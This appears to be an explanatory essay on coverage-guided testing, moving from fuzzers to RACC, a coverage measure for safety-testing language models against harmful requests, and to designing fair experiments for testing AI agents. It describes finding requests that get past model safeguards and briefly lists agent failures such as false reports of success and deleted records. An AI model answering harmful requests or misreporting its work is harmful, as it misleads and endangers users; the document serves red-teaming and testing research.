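Using several coverage measures at once may be safer than looking for the best one. With 14 fuzzers per program, Wang and colleagues crashed 94 contest programs when all 14 used plain branch coverage, and 109 when each measure guided two fuzzers. Letting all the fuzzers share inputs raised this to 110. An agent tester can compute most signals from the same trajectory, but shouldn't keep every run that is new on any of them, because that rule is more sensitive than any single signal and would make the corpus grow fastest.

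### Neuron coverage and RACC

Branch coverage is of little use for testing a neural network because almost every input runs the same code. Researchers instead measured neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues found that generating inputs to activate more neurons revealed fewer defects and made the inputs less natural.

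*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix two problems with neuron coverage in language models. Some versions take too much computation for models with billions of neurons, and all of them count activity unrelated to the failures the tester cares about. RACC is for safety testing, where a failure means the model answers a harmful request it should refuse.

RACC starts with 100 harmful requests and records the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its middle layers compute for each one. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the 64 directions along which these states vary most. For a new request *x*, the activation of direction *j* is:

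*f*ⱼ(*x*) = *v*ⱼ · (*h*(*x*) − *μ*)

Here *h*(*x*) is the hidden state, *μ* is the average over the first 100 requests and *v*ⱼ is the direction. Three of RACC's six measures count individual directions, such as the share that at least one test activates strongly. The other three count combinations, such as pairs of directions that one request activates together.

Wei and colleagues added equal numbers of different requests to the same starting suite to separate quality from size. The table gives the average change in coverage for three open models on one of the two benchmarks. The neuron column shows the average of five older measures.

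| Requests added | RACC | Neuron measures |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Rewordings of requests already present | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless requests | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Requests known to get past the safeguards | +17.9% | +12.9% |

The neuron measures gave harmless requests the highest scores, which is the neural version of false novelty. RACC ranked the groups sensibly. This ranking supports a version of the claim about suites of equal size, but the experiment starts from known failures and checks that coverage goes up, whereas a search needs high coverage to lead to unknown failures.

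Another experiment came closer to testing prediction. Wei and colleagues mixed successful attempts with failed ones, which made up 70% of the pool, and picked batches by how much coverage each added. After half the batches, those chosen using RACC contained 110 to 115 successes on average, depending on the version, compared with 89 for the neuron measures. The experiment used RACC only to select existing requests, not to guide the creation of new ones.

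RACC also depends on knowing what kind of failure to look for. When Wei and colleagues built the directions from two categories of harm and tested suites from other categories, the combination measures fell by 34%. They treat this as evidence that RACC measures the right concepts, but it is also a weakness in a search, because an unexpected kind of failure would add little coverage.

RACC is hard to apply to agents because it needs the model's hidden states, which a provider's API normally doesn't expose. Wei and colleagues tested models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and leave closed models as an open question. They measured single requests, and a 40-step trajectory would need a rule for combining hidden states across steps.

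### From fuzzers to agents

The suite-size problem is worse for agents, because longer runs have more chances both to produce something new and to go wrong. Two searches with 100 runs each can still differ in size if one has longer runs.

Coverage of agent trajectories can also saturate while faults remain undiscovered. In the 2022 fuzzing study, campaigns covered most of their branches in the first 15 minutes but kept finding bugs for hours. Running a faulty line of code often doesn't expose the bug, because the program may also need to be in a particular state. The double refund is a similar case.

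Keeping too many faults in the corpus hurts agent testing more because it allows so few runs. Suppose one in ten variants of a particular kept fault causes a failure. If a search of 100 runs keeps ten faults and divides its runs evenly among them, it tries ten variants of that fault and has a 65% chance of finding a failure from it. If the search keeps 80 faults, it tries about 1.25 variants of each, and the chance drops to 12%.

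Other parts of the fuzzing evidence don't apply to agent testing. At AFL++'s ideal speed of 500 executions a second, a 23-hour campaign makes 41 million runs. A signal that slightly improves the odds of finding a fault can help over that many runs but be undetectable over 100. Fuzzers can also usually replay an input and get the same result, which let Wang and colleagues trace their crash chains. They also have crashes and memory errors as an oracle. The engineers who sorted the 409 bugs at least knew that each report recorded a real error, while an agent tester may first have to work out whether the run failed.

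### A fair test of prediction

To test a signal for agents, a tester should compare searches that differ only in which faults they keep. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman give similar advice for fuzzers, recommending that developers compare a new technique with the same fuzzer without it. The mutations, starting faults, agent, oracle and number of variants per kept fault should all stay the same. Three controls are useful:

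| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Keep every fault | That the search would do as well without a signal |
| Keep faults at random, at the same rate as the signal | That the benefit comes only from having a smaller corpus |
| Work through a list of fault types and places | That the faults are few enough to try without a search |

Every search should get the same budget. Baseline runs and reruns that confirm a new signature count towards it, because the extra runs a noisy signal requires should come out of that search's budget. A limit on total tokens, including the judge's, would stop a search from gaining an advantage through longer runs.

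The outcome should be the number of distinct, confirmed failures. After each search, the tester reruns each fault whose run failed and counts the failure only if it happens clearly more often than in the baseline runs. These reruns measure the result, so they can have a separate budget that is the same for every search. Failures that a single fix would prevent count once.

The tester also needs to set some failures aside for evaluation. Choosing a signal involves many small decisions, such as which arguments to include or which categories to give the judge. If the tester makes these decisions after looking at the double refund, the signal will probably be good at finding double refunds. Böhme and colleagues recommend developing a fuzzer on one set of programs and evaluating it on another. For agents, the second set should contain different kinds of failure as well as different tasks. The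 tester might develop the signal using duplicated actions, freeze it, and then count the wrong amounts, deleted records and false reports of success it helps find.

One task isn't enough to compare fault-search methods. When Madadi and colleagues ranked fuzzers by the bugs found in a single FuzzBench program, the ranking had a correlation of 0.07 with the ranking on another program. *Fuzzing* (2022) found that rankings also depend on program size and starting inputs, so the tasks should vary in length. Böhme and colleagues recommend at least ten programs and ten campaigns per program.

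Comparing guided and unguided searches takes many repetitions because failures are rare. Suppose a guided search finds three distinct failures on average and an unguided one finds two, with both counts following Poisson distributions. With ten searches of each kind, the expected difference is only 1.4 times its standard error, which chance could easily explain. With 100 of each, it is 4.5 times its standard error.

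Testing five signals and three controls on ten tasks would take 80,000 runs, with ten searches per task for each signal or control and 100 runs per search. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run costs $5 to $15, which would bring the total to between $400,000 and $1.2 million. If the runs were as short as those in his study, which cost about three cents each, the total would be around $2,400.

### Reusing stored runs

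A tester could save agent runs by running the agent first and simulating the searches afterwards. With 12 fault types and 40 steps, each task has 480 faults. The tester runs each fault five times and stores the trajectories and the oracle's verdicts. When a simulated search selects a fault, it draws one of that fault's five stored runs at random. Ten tasks need 24,000 real runs, after which the tester can repeat the simulated searches thousands of times with any signal that the stored data support. The tester has to record environment snapshots from the start.

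A tester can also use stored runs to check directly whether a signal predicts undiscovered failures. For each fault whose run did not fail, the tester sees whether faults one mutation away, such as the same timeout one step later, cause such failures. If the signal is predictive, they should do so more often when the original run had a new signature than when it had a familiar one. Comparing faults on the same task and at similar points in the run keeps task difficulty and run length from producing the difference by themselves.

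Five runs per fault can miss failures, since one that occurs in 20% of runs would be absent from all five about a third of the time. The simulation is also limited to faults in the grid, so it can't test a search that generates new content for a tool's reply. The tester could use the simulation to eliminate weak signals without new live runs, then test the remaining one or two live, on tasks and failures that weren't used to choose them.
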